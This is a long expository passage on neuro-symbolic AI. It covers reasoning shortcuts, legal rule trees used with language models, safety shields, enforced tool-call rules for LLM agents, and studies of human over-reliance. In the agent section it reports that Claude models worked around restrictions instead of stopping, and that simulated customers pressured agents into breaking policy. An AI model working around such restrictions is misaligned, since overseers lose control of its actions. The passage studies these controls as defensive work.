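All these corrections assume that the network's concepts mean what their names suggest. This assumption fails in a reasoning shortcut, where a system applies the right rules to wrongly recognised concepts and still reaches the right answer. The term comes from *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), which found the problem in DeepProbLog.

The car's rule treats red lights and pedestrians alike, so a network that confuses them makes no mistakes in training. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) imagine reusing the network in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. The table shows what happens if the network has swapped the two names.

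| Scene | Network reports | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule | Right action in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Nothing | Drive | Drive | Drive |
| Red light only | Pedestrian | Stop | Stop | Drive |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stop | Drive | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The ordinary rule gives the right action in all four scenes. Under the emergency rule, the ambulance waits at an empty crossing and drives at a pedestrian on an open road.

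DeepProbLog gives a probability of exactly zero to any conclusion that contradicts its rules, and this guarantee held throughout. Neither a veto nor a formal proof that the ambulance always stops for "pedestrian" would have helped, because both would apply to the network's concept of a pedestrian and not to actual people.

In ordinary driving, the log would contain entries such as "red light, therefore stop" for images with a pedestrian and no traffic light. A supervisor who compared the entries with the images would find the fault quickly, but would never find it by checking only whether the car stopped when it should.

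Shortcuts exist because many wrong readings can fit the same answers. Suppose an addition program has only two training examples, a 3 and a 2 that make 5, and a 4 and a 5 that make 9. There are six ways to assign digits to the first pair and ten to the second, so 60 readings fit the data and 59 of them are wrong. A third example, a 2 and a 4 that make 6, reduces the number of readings to six. A fourth, two 2s that make 4, leaves only the right one, because it fixes the 2 and the other digits follow.

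Weaker training signals give the network more room to satisfy the rule while misreading the digits. Marra and colleagues describe a three-image version of the task in which the program learns only that the first two digits must add up to the third. The network can always satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0.

More data does not always help. Suppose the answer is "yes" exactly when an odd number of three facts are true. A network that gets the same two facts wrong every time still gives the right answer in every case.

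### How common shortcuts are, and what reduces them

Marconato and colleagues tested three hybrids on the odd-number task and on digit addition, with every possible combination in the training data. The hybrids were DeepProbLog; Semantic Loss, which penalises a network during training for breaking the rules; and Logic Tensor Networks, which turn the rules into degrees of truth. For each method and task, they collected 30 trained models that fitted the data almost perfectly. All the models for the odd-number task had learned a shortcut, as had 83% to 100% of those for addition, depending on the method.

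The share fell to zero when the researchers made the models recognise each concept separately, for example by running the same network on one digit at a time. But this is hard with a street scene, where the traffic light and the pedestrian are in the same image.

It also fails if the training data leaves out too much. In another version of digit addition, the researchers used only 16 of the 100 possible pairs and never mixed odd and even digits. The network could then read even digits as odd and odd digits as even and still get every sum right. The three methods scored 85 to 99 out of 100 on the sums, but less than 1 on the digits.

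Labelling some of the digits by hand barely helped DeepProbLog or Logic Tensor Networks, and raised the digit score for Semantic Loss to only 22. When the researchers also added a penalty that encourages a network to use all ten digits equally often, the scores rose to 88 for DeepProbLog and 99 for Logic Tensor Networks, but only to 42 for Semantic Loss.

Training on two tasks at once worked best. In a small experiment, models that learned only addition scored about 0 on the digits, and models that learned only multiplication scored 38 to 78. Models that learned both scored 98 to 100. Two digits that add up to 5 could be 1 and 4 or 2 and 3, but if they also multiply to 6, they must be 2 and 3.

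The same remedy would partly work for the car. Suppose engineers train it on both ordinary and emergency driving. A network that fits both must report a pedestrian exactly when there is one, because the emergency rule depends on it. It must also report a red light when that is the only reason to stop. But it could still report a red light whenever there is a pedestrian, whether or not the light is red, since the car has to stop anyway. A third rule could expose this remaining error.

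Real driving images were harder. The BDD-OIA data set contains more than 20,000 dashcam images with labels for 21 concepts and four actions. Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog on it, with these F1 scores:

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With the penalty for uneven use of concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

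Concept labels made the report much more accurate, but they lowered the score on the actions by three points, and many concepts were still wrong. Some of the labels were poor, especially those for turning left. A developer who chose between these versions by their actions alone would pick one with less accurate concepts.

Bortolotti and colleagues later tested the ambulance scenario on computer-generated street scenes. When the emergency rule replaced the ordinary one, DeepProbLog's score on the actions fell from 80 to 62 and that of Logic Tensor Networks from 82 to 72. An ordinary network with no written rules fell further, from 93 to 47, so the hybrids kept some of the expected advantage. But a network that used CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, fell only from 90 to 81, so good pretrained vision helped more than explicit rules in this test.

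Their benchmark suite, rsbench, can also count the readings that fit a task before anyone trains a model. A count above 1 means that a shortcut is possible. With complete data, a rule that requires three facts to be true has a count of 6, because the three names can be assigned to the facts in any order, and the odd-number rule has a count of 24. With a single training example, the odd-number rule's count rises to 192. A supervisor could ask for this count before approving a design, although the method does not work for BDD-OIA.

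*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the red light and pedestrian being interchangeable. Its method searches for them with a logic solver and adds constraints until they are gone. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) instead encode rules and constraints together in one matrix, which changes how the rules guide training. They find that how designers connect the rules to the network matters a great deal.

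If a shortcut can't be ruled out, a system can at least report which concepts are doubtful. Ordinary hybrids do this badly because they are usually very confident in their wrong concepts. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) describes training several networks that all fit the rules but interpret the concepts differently. Where the networks disagree, the supervisor can tell that the training data has not settled what the concept means. On BDD-OIA, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 84 to 58 percentage points, which is still very large. Using the disagreements to choose which images people should label also improved the concepts more than labelling random images did.

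A supervisor with little time for labelling should therefore choose scenes in which the concepts appear separately. A few images of a pedestrian on an open road would show whether the car can tell pedestrians from red lights, which a thousand images of pedestrians crossing at red lights would not.

### A criminal statute as a tree of questions

A language model has already learned something about what words mean, so it can answer questions about a text without first learning the concepts from final verdicts. In *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, von Cossel (2026) uses one this way to judge whether social media posts are illegal under section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, which covers incitement to hatred. Rulemapping is a method for drawing a law as a tree of yes-or-no questions. German courts, law firms and public agencies have used a version without language models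 for more than two decades.

In a simplified tree for the main part of the offence, a post is punishable only if it meets three conditions:

- **Attack:** it incites hatred, or calls for violent or arbitrary measures.
- **Public peace:** it is suited to disturbing the public peace.
- **Target:** it is aimed at a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, at a section of the population, or at an individual for belonging to one of these.

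The language model answers each of the six questions separately, using short legal notes written for that question. An ordinary program then combines the answers and gives the verdict.

One post in the data calls ethnic Germans "potatoes" and demands that they be wiped out. This is a call for violence, and Germans count as a protected target. But on the legal view that von Cossel follows, an attack on the majority population does not threaten the public peace in the required sense. The post fails that condition, so the verdict is "not punishable" regardless of how offensive it is.

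Von Cossel tested a slightly finer tree on 1,000 German posts. Two lay annotators had labelled each post, and the main results use the 868 on which they agreed. For comparison, the same models judged each post from a long prompt that contained the legal definitions and explained how the conditions combine. Precision is the share of flagged posts that were punishable, and recall is the share of punishable posts that the system flagged.

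| Model | Tree: precision | Tree: recall | Long prompt: precision | Long prompt: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| GPT-o1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| OSS 120B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Overall accuracy was 90% to 98% with the tree and 78% to 90% with the long prompt. A short prompt without legal material did about as badly as the long one, with a precision of 0.28 to 0.37. Models on their own tended to flag anything offensive. For example, most of the prompted versions flagged Holocaust denial, which German law covers in a different subsection.

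The tree made two of the models miss at least half of the punishable posts, because a single wrong "no" to a required condition clears a post. If a model recognises each of three conditions 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it finds 0.95³ = 86% of the punishable posts. If it recognises each one only 52% of the time, it finds 14%, as GPT-5 mini did. A cautious model can therefore miss most of the punishable posts even if its accuracy on each question looks tolerable.

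A legal expert labelled 102 posts and found only nine punishable, so high accuracy can hide a failure to find them. A program that always answered "not punishable" would have been right 91% of the time. GPT-5 mini with the tree was right 90% of the time but found none of the nine. GPT-4o with the tree found eight and raised five false alarms. With the long prompt, it found all nine but raised 22 false alarms. Nine punishable posts are too few to rank the models.

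There are other reasons for caution. Von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group, and the experiments used a commercial version of the method. The tree's author refined it on about 50 other posts, which may have given it an advantage over the prompts. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow a long legal prompt more closely.

A reviewer can see which condition decided a case, read the notes behind that question and dispute the answer. If a court changes the meaning of "public peace", a lawyer can rewrite the notes for that one question. The reviewer cannot see why the model answered yes or no, and a correct verdict is weak evidence that its answers were correct. For the "potatoes" post, the model could wrongly decide that Germans are not a protected group and still reach the right verdict. Von Cossel scored only the final verdicts, although the data set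 has labels for 15 legal elements. Checking the answers against those labels would show how often the tree reached a correct verdict despite a wrong answer.

### The price of readable rules

Someone has to write the rules or use computing time to find them. The hate speech tree took a legal researcher about three hours to build and another four or five to refine. That is little work for one subsection of one law, but Yang considers it unworkable to write rules by hand for everything a general-purpose language model covers. As evidence, he cites Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to encode general knowledge.

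In *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies*, Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael (2026) had a program find the rules itself. Each input was a row of eight handwritten digits, where a 1 meant a fact was true and a 2 meant it was false. A hidden set of rules turned the eight facts into a yes or no. The program started with no rules and an untrained network. In each generation, it made copies of the current system, added a new rule to most of them, trained them all and kept one of the most successful.

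Across 150 runs, the median system's final accuracy was almost 99%. Ordinary networks trained directly on the answers reached a median above 98%, although a few failed to learn. Thoma and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary network performs as well or better with much less computation, and describe the difference as the trade-off for interpretability.

The published settings allow a rough estimate of that extra computation. The ordinary network went through the training data 100 times. Each generation of the rule-learning program trained at least 12 networks for five passes each, or at least 60 passes, so two generations took more passes than the ordinary network's whole training. One published run needed 74 generations, or at least 4,440 passes, not counting the work of reasoning backwards from the rules to train the networks.

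That run also spent generations 3 to 21 stuck on a false solution. Suppose the program has the rule "if the first two facts are true, answer yes". If the network reads every digit as a 1, the rule always applies, so the program always answers yes and is right whenever yes is the correct answer. This can score well enough for the program to keep the rule. A person who read the rule would think the program was checking two facts, when its answers did not depend on the images.

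Thoma and colleagues argue that the extra burden is justified in fields such as medicine and credit, where experts need to inspect and change the rules. Their experiment supports the claim that a program can learn such rules, but they did not test whether anyone could use the rules to find or fix a mistake.

This takes less work where the rules already exist, as with arithmetic or traffic law. In the addition task, the given rule helped DeepProbLog learn in fewer steps than the ordinary network. Using the rules still takes computation, though. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, as in BDD-OIA, each image has 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, possible combinations. To avoid checking each one, DeepProbLog converts the rules into a compact circuit that reuses calculations, but Marra and colleagues warn that for some sets of rules the circuit itself grows exponentially.

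They also describe methods that calculate a lower and an upper limit for a probability and narrow the gap step by step. A car that must brake whenever the probability of "stop" is above 0.5 could save time by braking as soon as the lower limit passes 0.5, without working out the exact probability.

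## Shields: rules that can block a learned action

A program can also let a trained network choose actions and use explicit rules only to stop particular mistakes. A shield, which has the same purpose as CLARION's veto, blocks or replaces any action that could break a formal rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives a complete method for building a shield, with a proof.

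The shield has to act early, because blocking an action at the last moment may not prevent a violation. A car heading for a cliff, for example, must brake long before it reaches the edge. Before the system starts to learn, a program therefore works out every situation from which a violation might become unavoidable, and the shield keeps the system out of all of them.

### A water tank worked by hand

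Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot water tank as one example. A learning program opens and closes the inlet valve to save energy, with no information about how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

The engineer writes these requirements in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always" and X means "at the next step", which here is one second later. The rule for closing the valve is:

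G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

In words, if the valve is open now and closed one second from now, it must still be closed two and three seconds from now. This is a safety rule, meaning that any violation shows up within a finite time. "The tank must be full at some point" is not a safety rule, because however long the tank has gone without being full, it could still fill later.

The engineer also supplies a rough model of the environment, called an abstraction. In this example, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. The level therefore rises by 0 to 2 litres per second with the valve open and falls by 0 to 1 with it closed. The model leaves out the heater because the safety rules do not concern energy use.

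A 10-litre tank measured in whole litres is small enough to solve by hand. The level must stay between 1 and 9. A state consists of the level, the valve setting, and the number of seconds (0, 1 or 2) for which the valve must still keep that setting, which gives 9 × 2 × 3 = 54 states. The program treats the problem as a game against an opponent who controls the water and always chooses the worst flow. It works backwards from failure:

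1. It marks every state from which the next second could bring the level to 0 or 10, whatever the controller does. With the valve locked open, these are levels 8 and 9. With the valve locked closed, it is level 1.
2. It marks every state from which the controller can't avoid the risk of entering a marked state. This adds levels 6 and 7 if the valve is locked open for two more seconds, and level 2 if it is locked closed for two more seconds.
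3. It repeats the check, finds nothing new and stops.

The program has marked nine states, and the controller can always keep the tank safe from the other 45. The shield allows an action only if every possible result is one of those 45 states. When the valve is free to change, this gives the following instructions:

| Level (litres) | Valve now closed | Valve now open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Must open | Must stay open |
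| 2–3 | May open or stay closed | Must stay open |
| 4–7 | Must stay closed | May close or stay open |
| 8–9 | Must stay closed | Must close |

A shield that looked only one second ahead would let the controller open the valve at level 7, since the level could rise only to 9 in that second. But the valve would have to stay open for another two seconds, and the tank could overflow.

The tank in the paper holds 100 litres, and its game has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, which is 6 litres (three seconds at 2 litres per second) below the highest safe level of 99.

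### Before the choice or after it

A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses. With the valve closed and 5 litres in the small tank, the list contains only "stay closed". This is the same as training in an environment without unsafe actions, so a learning method that would normally find the best policy still finds the best safe policy. The learner usually needs the shield's state as input, as well as the environment's. For example, it can't predict how the list will change without information about how long the valve must keep its setting.

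A post-posed shield lets the learner choose first and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. The learner doesn't even need to know that the shield exists, so an engineer can add one to a finished network without retraining it. If the network is still learning, the engineer must decide what it should learn from a blocked choice. Suppose it proposes opening the valve at 5 litres and the shield keeps the valve closed:

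- The engineer can punish the proposal. The network then learns that opening the valve at 5 litres is bad without ever flooding the floor. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that it may still propose unsafe actions after training.
- The engineer can instead credit the proposal with the reward from keeping the valve closed. The network then learns that "open" is as good as "stay closed" at this level, which is harmless only while the shield translates one into the other.

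In both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training. A preemptive shield has to stay too because, as with CLARION's veto, the network gets no feedback on actions it never performs.

The learner can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield picks the first safe one. This lets the network learn from several actions at once. In a grid world where a robot had to avoid a moving opponent, only the robot that ranked three actions and received no punishment for blocked ones found the best route. Robots that proposed one action at a time, or that received punishments, learned worse routes.

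### The conditions of the guarantee

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield always leaves at least one action available and never allows a violation as long as the environment behaves as the model permits. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation whatever the learner did.

The proof depends on the rule, the model and the sensor labels being right. If a burst pipe lets 3 litres per second into the small tank, the shield still allows the valve to open when the level is 3 litres, and three seconds later the level could be 12. If a faulty gauge reads 3 when the level is 5, the tank can overflow even at the normal flow. A network that misrecognises concepts, for example by confusing pedestrians with red lights, would give a shield wrong labels in the same way.

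When the environment does something the model rules out, the game counts the result as a win for the controller, since the shield only has to work where the model is correct. The proof no longer applies after such an event, so a supervisor needs a separate alarm to detect it.

An engineer can't solve this by making the model as cautious as possible. If she allows for an inflow of up to 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 1 litre could bring the level to 10 within three seconds, while keeping it closed could empty the tank. Working backwards then marks all 54 states, so no shield exists for this tank. She would need a bigger tank, a better valve or evidence that the flow never exceeds 2 litres per second.

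### Experiments with and without a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the submarine game *Seaquest* and the water tank. The computation times they report for the shields were all two seconds or less. In the grid worlds, only robots without a shield received negative rewards. The car without a shield was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the tank, learners with and without a shield found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In *Seaquest*, the shield kept the submarine from breaking either of the game's two safety rules, and the score was about the same as without a shield.

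A large penalty for unsafe actions worked less well than a shield. In one of the grid worlds, a robot trained with the penalty never earned as much reward as the shielded robot.

These results show that a shield need not reduce performance, but the conditions were favourable. The grid-world models were exact, and the *Seaquest* shield took its inputs from the simulator's internal state instead of the screen, so errors in interpreting the screen could not affect it.

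### When the labels are uncertain

A camera may report an obstacle with a probability of 0.8, but the shields described so far need a yes or a no. Rounding turns 0.8 into a certain obstacle and 0.4 into none, although a 40% chance of a collision is hardly safe. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, keep the probabilities. For each action a, their shield calculates:

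new probability of a = (network's probability of a × chance that a is safe) / overall chance of a safe action

The overall chance of acting safely is the average of each action's chance of being safe, weighted by how likely the network is to choose that action. In the paper's example, an obstacle is ahead with a probability of 0.8, and accelerating towards it causes a crash 90% of the time. Accelerating is therefore safe with a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

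Suppose a car's network accelerates with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise brakes. Accelerating is safe with a probability of 0.28, and braking is always safe, so the chance of a safe action is 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.424. With the shield, the car accelerates with a probability of 0.224 / 0.424, or about 0.53, and the chance of a safe action rises to about 0.62. But the car still accelerates more than half the time, and when it does, it will probably crash. This kind of shield blocks an action completely only when the chance that the action is safe is exactly zero. Otherwise, a strong enough preference in the network can outweigh the shield, much as in CLARION's weighted sum.

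Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training that teaches the network itself to prefer safe actions. The shield can calculate the safety of every available action, so the network learns about dangerous actions without trying them.

Experiments in three games compared the probabilistic shield with a yes-or-no shield and with no shield. The agents had to avoid fires, ghosts or driving onto the grass. With sensors more than 99% accurate, the probabilistic shield led to 51% fewer violations during training than no shield and 24.5% fewer than the yes-or-no shield. Rewards were 4.5% and 6.5% higher, respectively. About half of the violations seen without a shield still occurred, which may be tolerable in a game but not in a warehouse.

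In the racing game, the shield's model was poor because the sensors detected nearby grass but not the car's momentum. Even with perfect readings, the yes-or-no shield caused 18% more violations than no shield. The two other methods could sometimes choose actions that the sensor readings counted against. The probabilistic shield reduced violations by 50%, and a yes-or-no shield that accepted a few actions at random reduced them by 38%.

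Probabilistic shields take much longer to compute when they look further ahead. In the ghost game, looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced violations by about 30%, but evaluating the rules took 0.66 seconds instead of 0.01. With four steps, it took 27 seconds, and Yang and colleagues report no game results for that setting. The later *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes that specifying several steps exactly can also be cumbersome.

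### Enforced rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as a program that sends a payment or deletes a file. Each call has a name and arguments, so ordinary software can check it before it runs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for such checks. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule triggered by a bank transfer could require the user's approval if the recipient is not a family member. Other responses stop the agent, run a preset action or make the model reconsider.

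Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on code-writing agents, household robots and simulated self-driving cars. The rules cut the robots' completion of dangerous tasks, such as pouring water on a laptop, from as much as 79% in a category to zero. The robots' completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. With the rules in force, the cars obeyed the law in all eight scenarios. Checking the rules' conditions took one to three milliseconds, compared with an average of 25 seconds per task for the code-writing agents and 10 seconds for the robots.

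For the agent that wrote code, the paper reports that the rules caught over 90% of risky programs. Its table shows that they flagged 333 (79%) of the 422 programs the agent tried to run after risky instructions. The higher figure fits if one leaves out 58 programs from two categories where the agent's code did not contain the fault in question. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. They had also written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the test covered only known dangers.

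Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, enforce rules about the order of actions, such as checking a customer's identity before opening an order. Their program checks each tool call against the log of earlier calls and makes the model produce another if the first would break a rule. They compared this with merely putting the policy in the prompt, on ordinary customer service tasks:

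| Model and task | Prompt only: obeyed policy | Prompt only: finished and obeyed | Enforced: obeyed policy | Enforced: finished and obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 100% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 100% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 100% | 42.8% |

In all but one of the four comparisons, GPT-5 on the airline tasks, the gap in compliance was larger when the simulated customer tried to make the agent break the rules. In the shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the policy in 23.5% of these cases with the prompt alone and in all of them with enforcement. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may follow a written policy more reliably.

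An instruction in a prompt is only one influence on a model, and the user's wishes or the model's effort to finish the task can outweigh it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An enforced rule works whether or not the model follows its instructions, but it controls only the actions that pass through the check that applies it.

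The perfect scores for enforcement are not very surprising, because if a program blocks every call that breaks a formal rule, the log can't contain a violation of that rule. Enforcement also did not reduce the number of tasks finished within the policy, which is a more informative result. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) gives one reason why blocking can even help, which is that the blocked action might otherwise have silently corrupted the data.

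However, enforcement turned few failures into successes. On the airline tasks, it raised Claude's compliance by 30 percentage points but the share of tasks finished within the policy by only 1.5 points. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) observes that agents often repeat a blocked call because they get no guidance on what to do instead. Its shield solves a game like the one for the water tank, with an opponent that chooses the tools' responses. The shield can then name the missing step, such as "check the distance before any booking". It also prevents the agent from finishing while a required task remains open, so it enforces some duties as well as prohibitions.

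Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent completed a task correctly in all five attempts. With their shield, GPT-5.4 mini's success rate rose from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on shop tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 55% to 64% on airline tasks and from 23% to 26% on shop tasks. These agents received the shield's verdicts as text. Where engineers can access the model's word probabilities, the shield can also prevent the model from choosing a forbidden tool by setting the probability of the tool's name to zero. This helped a small model, Llama 3.1, when it had trouble following the written advice.

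A second language model can judge each action instead of fixed rules, or in addition to them. *AgentTrust* (2026) compares rules alone with a combination in which a model reviews everything the rules have not already blocked:

| Check | False alarms among safe actions | Missed dangerous actions | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 2.1% | 6.4% | About 2 milliseconds |
| Rules and model | 4.8% | 0.3% | About 1.6 seconds when the model reviews an action |

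If 100 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the rules alone would miss about six of them and raise 208 false alarms. Adding the model would reduce the expected number of misses to below one but increase false alarms to 475. The model is therefore better suited to payments than to routine file searches, since a missed fraud does more harm than a short wait.

Fixed rules also take less computation to run. *NOMOS* (2026) uses a language model once to turn a written policy into rules, which ordinary software then enforces. On an airline benchmark, its success rate did not differ significantly from that of a system that used a model to check each action. The rules needed no language model calls during the test, compared with 347 for the model-based checker.

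### Rules that nobody can write down

Critics can object that the most important rules are too vague for a shield to check. No program can test an action against "do no harm", because harm depends on the circumstances. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent adjusting medication doses, which may be unacceptable in a hospital but allowed in a research laboratory.

In their experiments, a language model, OpenAI's o1, formalised vague rules, and some of the results were too broad or too narrow. Told not to pour liquids "to prevent unsafe results", the model wrote a rule that banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. Another rule was too narrow and let the robot heat a kettle full of wine. For the household robot, about 96% of the actions that the model's rules blocked were dangerous, but the rules caught only 71% of the dangerous actions.

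Supporters can reply that a rule can prevent some harm without defining harm. Wang and colleagues' own pouring rule, which stops the robot unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants, prevented 96 of the 250 dangerous scenarios for the robot. A list of permitted targets also fails more safely than a list of forbidden ones, because the robot stops needlessly when it meets an object nobody thought to list, instead of pouring liquid on what might be an appliance.

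When the rule can't settle a case, it can send the case to a person, as the transfer rule does. This works only while such cases are rare enough for someone to read them properly.

The reply is convincing for failures that people can name in advance. It is weaker for harm that comes from a series of permitted actions, or from what an agent writes to people, which Anand and colleagues' shield does not cover. It also depends on the formal rule meaning what its author intended, and even experts find it hard to translate their intentions into formal rules. In Anand and colleagues' example of a travel policy, two formal rules require the agent to check the distance before booking and forbid flights under 500 kilometres. An agent that checks the distance and then books nothing satisfies both, so the policy needs a third rule requiring a booking.

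One language model translates the policy, another writes test cases, and the results are compared. Agreement suggests that the translation is right but doesn't prove it, since both models can misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that rules that always give the same verdict for the same input are not necessarily correct or complete, and recommends tests written by people who did not write the rules. A supervisor can also review a sample of the actions the shield allowed, because a log of blocked actions contains only the dangers that someone foresaw.

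## Whether people catch more errors when they can read the model

A shield blocks actions without anyone watching, but many of the other claimed benefits of hybrids depend on a person reading the rules or concepts and noticing mistakes. People often miss a machine's mistakes. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested ratings, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

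Over-reliance usually means accepting a system's wrong output. A readable model should reduce it, since the reader can see where the advice comes from. Several experiments have tested this, with mixed results.

### Four experiments on apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people recruited online to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. Some also saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. The formula used either two of the facts or all eight. Only the presentation varied, so any difference in behaviour had to come from it.

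The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. The others first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing the prediction. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate on average.

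The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Neither formula adjusted for this unusual combination, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who could not, even though the formula showed where the excess came from.

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw any model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. They tested this on another 800 people by warning some of them that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula did worse again. With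 the warning, both groups corrected the model more, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

The model was a simple sum, not a set of rules, and the participants were not experts. A trained supervisor might do better. The researchers themselves were able to use the formula to find apartments that the model would overprice, because they studied it in advance and looked for inputs that would make it fail. A readable model may therefore help an auditor who searches for faults before a system goes into use, without helping the operator who has to judge one case after another.

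### Emails, sparrows and skin lesions

Concept bottleneck models, which base their answers on named concepts that a user can correct, are closer to the hybrids that combine recognition with rules. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested them with 363 people who judged whether emails were fraudulent and 342 who told two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Except for the 60%, the figures in the last column are calculated from the published averages and could be off by about five points because of rounding.

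| What people saw | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows, model right | Sparrows, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 76 | 73 | 74 | About 69 |
| The model's answer | 81 | 79 | 85 | About 55 |
| Answer and concepts | 83 | 82 | 90 | About 50 |
| Answer and concepts they could change | 83 | 83 | 89 | 60 |

With the sparrows, showing the concepts seems to have helped mainly by leading people to accept the model's correct answers. People who had no model may have done best on the images that the model got wrong, although the differences on those images were not significant. The results for error detection were better with the emails, where people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time when the model was wrong, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. This difference was only just significant (p = 0.047).

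About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. The others mostly changed the right ones, but the group as a whole changed only 22% of the wrongly detected concepts in the emails and 33% in the sparrow images. A supervisor who relied on these corrections would leave most of the errors in place. With the sparrows, people who changed concepts were more accurate than those who saw only the model's answer (86% against 79%), though they may also have been more diligent to begin with.

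Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave a similar model to 12 clinicians with dermatology expertise. The model diagnosed 70% of the images correctly. The clinicians agreed with its diagnosis in 82% of the cases where they changed no concepts, and with its first diagnosis in 66% of the cases where they changed some. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that changing concepts helps people calibrate their trust. But the clinicians may have changed concepts more often when they already doubted the model's diagnosis.

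Clinicians who used the feature were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. The changes often made the concepts more accurate without improving the diagnosis, which suggests that the model gave the concepts different weights than the clinicians did. In a second study, with 104 blackjack players, showing the concepts significantly improved play, but letting people change them brought no further significant gain.

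### Explanations that helped

Dermatologists did benefit from explanations in a larger study by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. The 76 dermatologists each judged 16 images of moles and melanomas, first with an AI's diagnosis alone and then with an explanation in medical terms that also marked the relevant region. Their average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, or about one more correct diagnosis per 36 images. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. They saw the same images both times, so practice may account for part of the gain.

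An earlier study by the same group, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations significantly raised doctors' confidence and trust, but not their accuracy. That system showed every explanation it produced, including doubtful ones, while the later one showed only the explanation it was most confident about. Chanda and colleagues think the extra information may have confused the doctors. The later system was also more accurate, and doctors in that study had fewer other tasks, so comparing the two studies does not isolate the cause.

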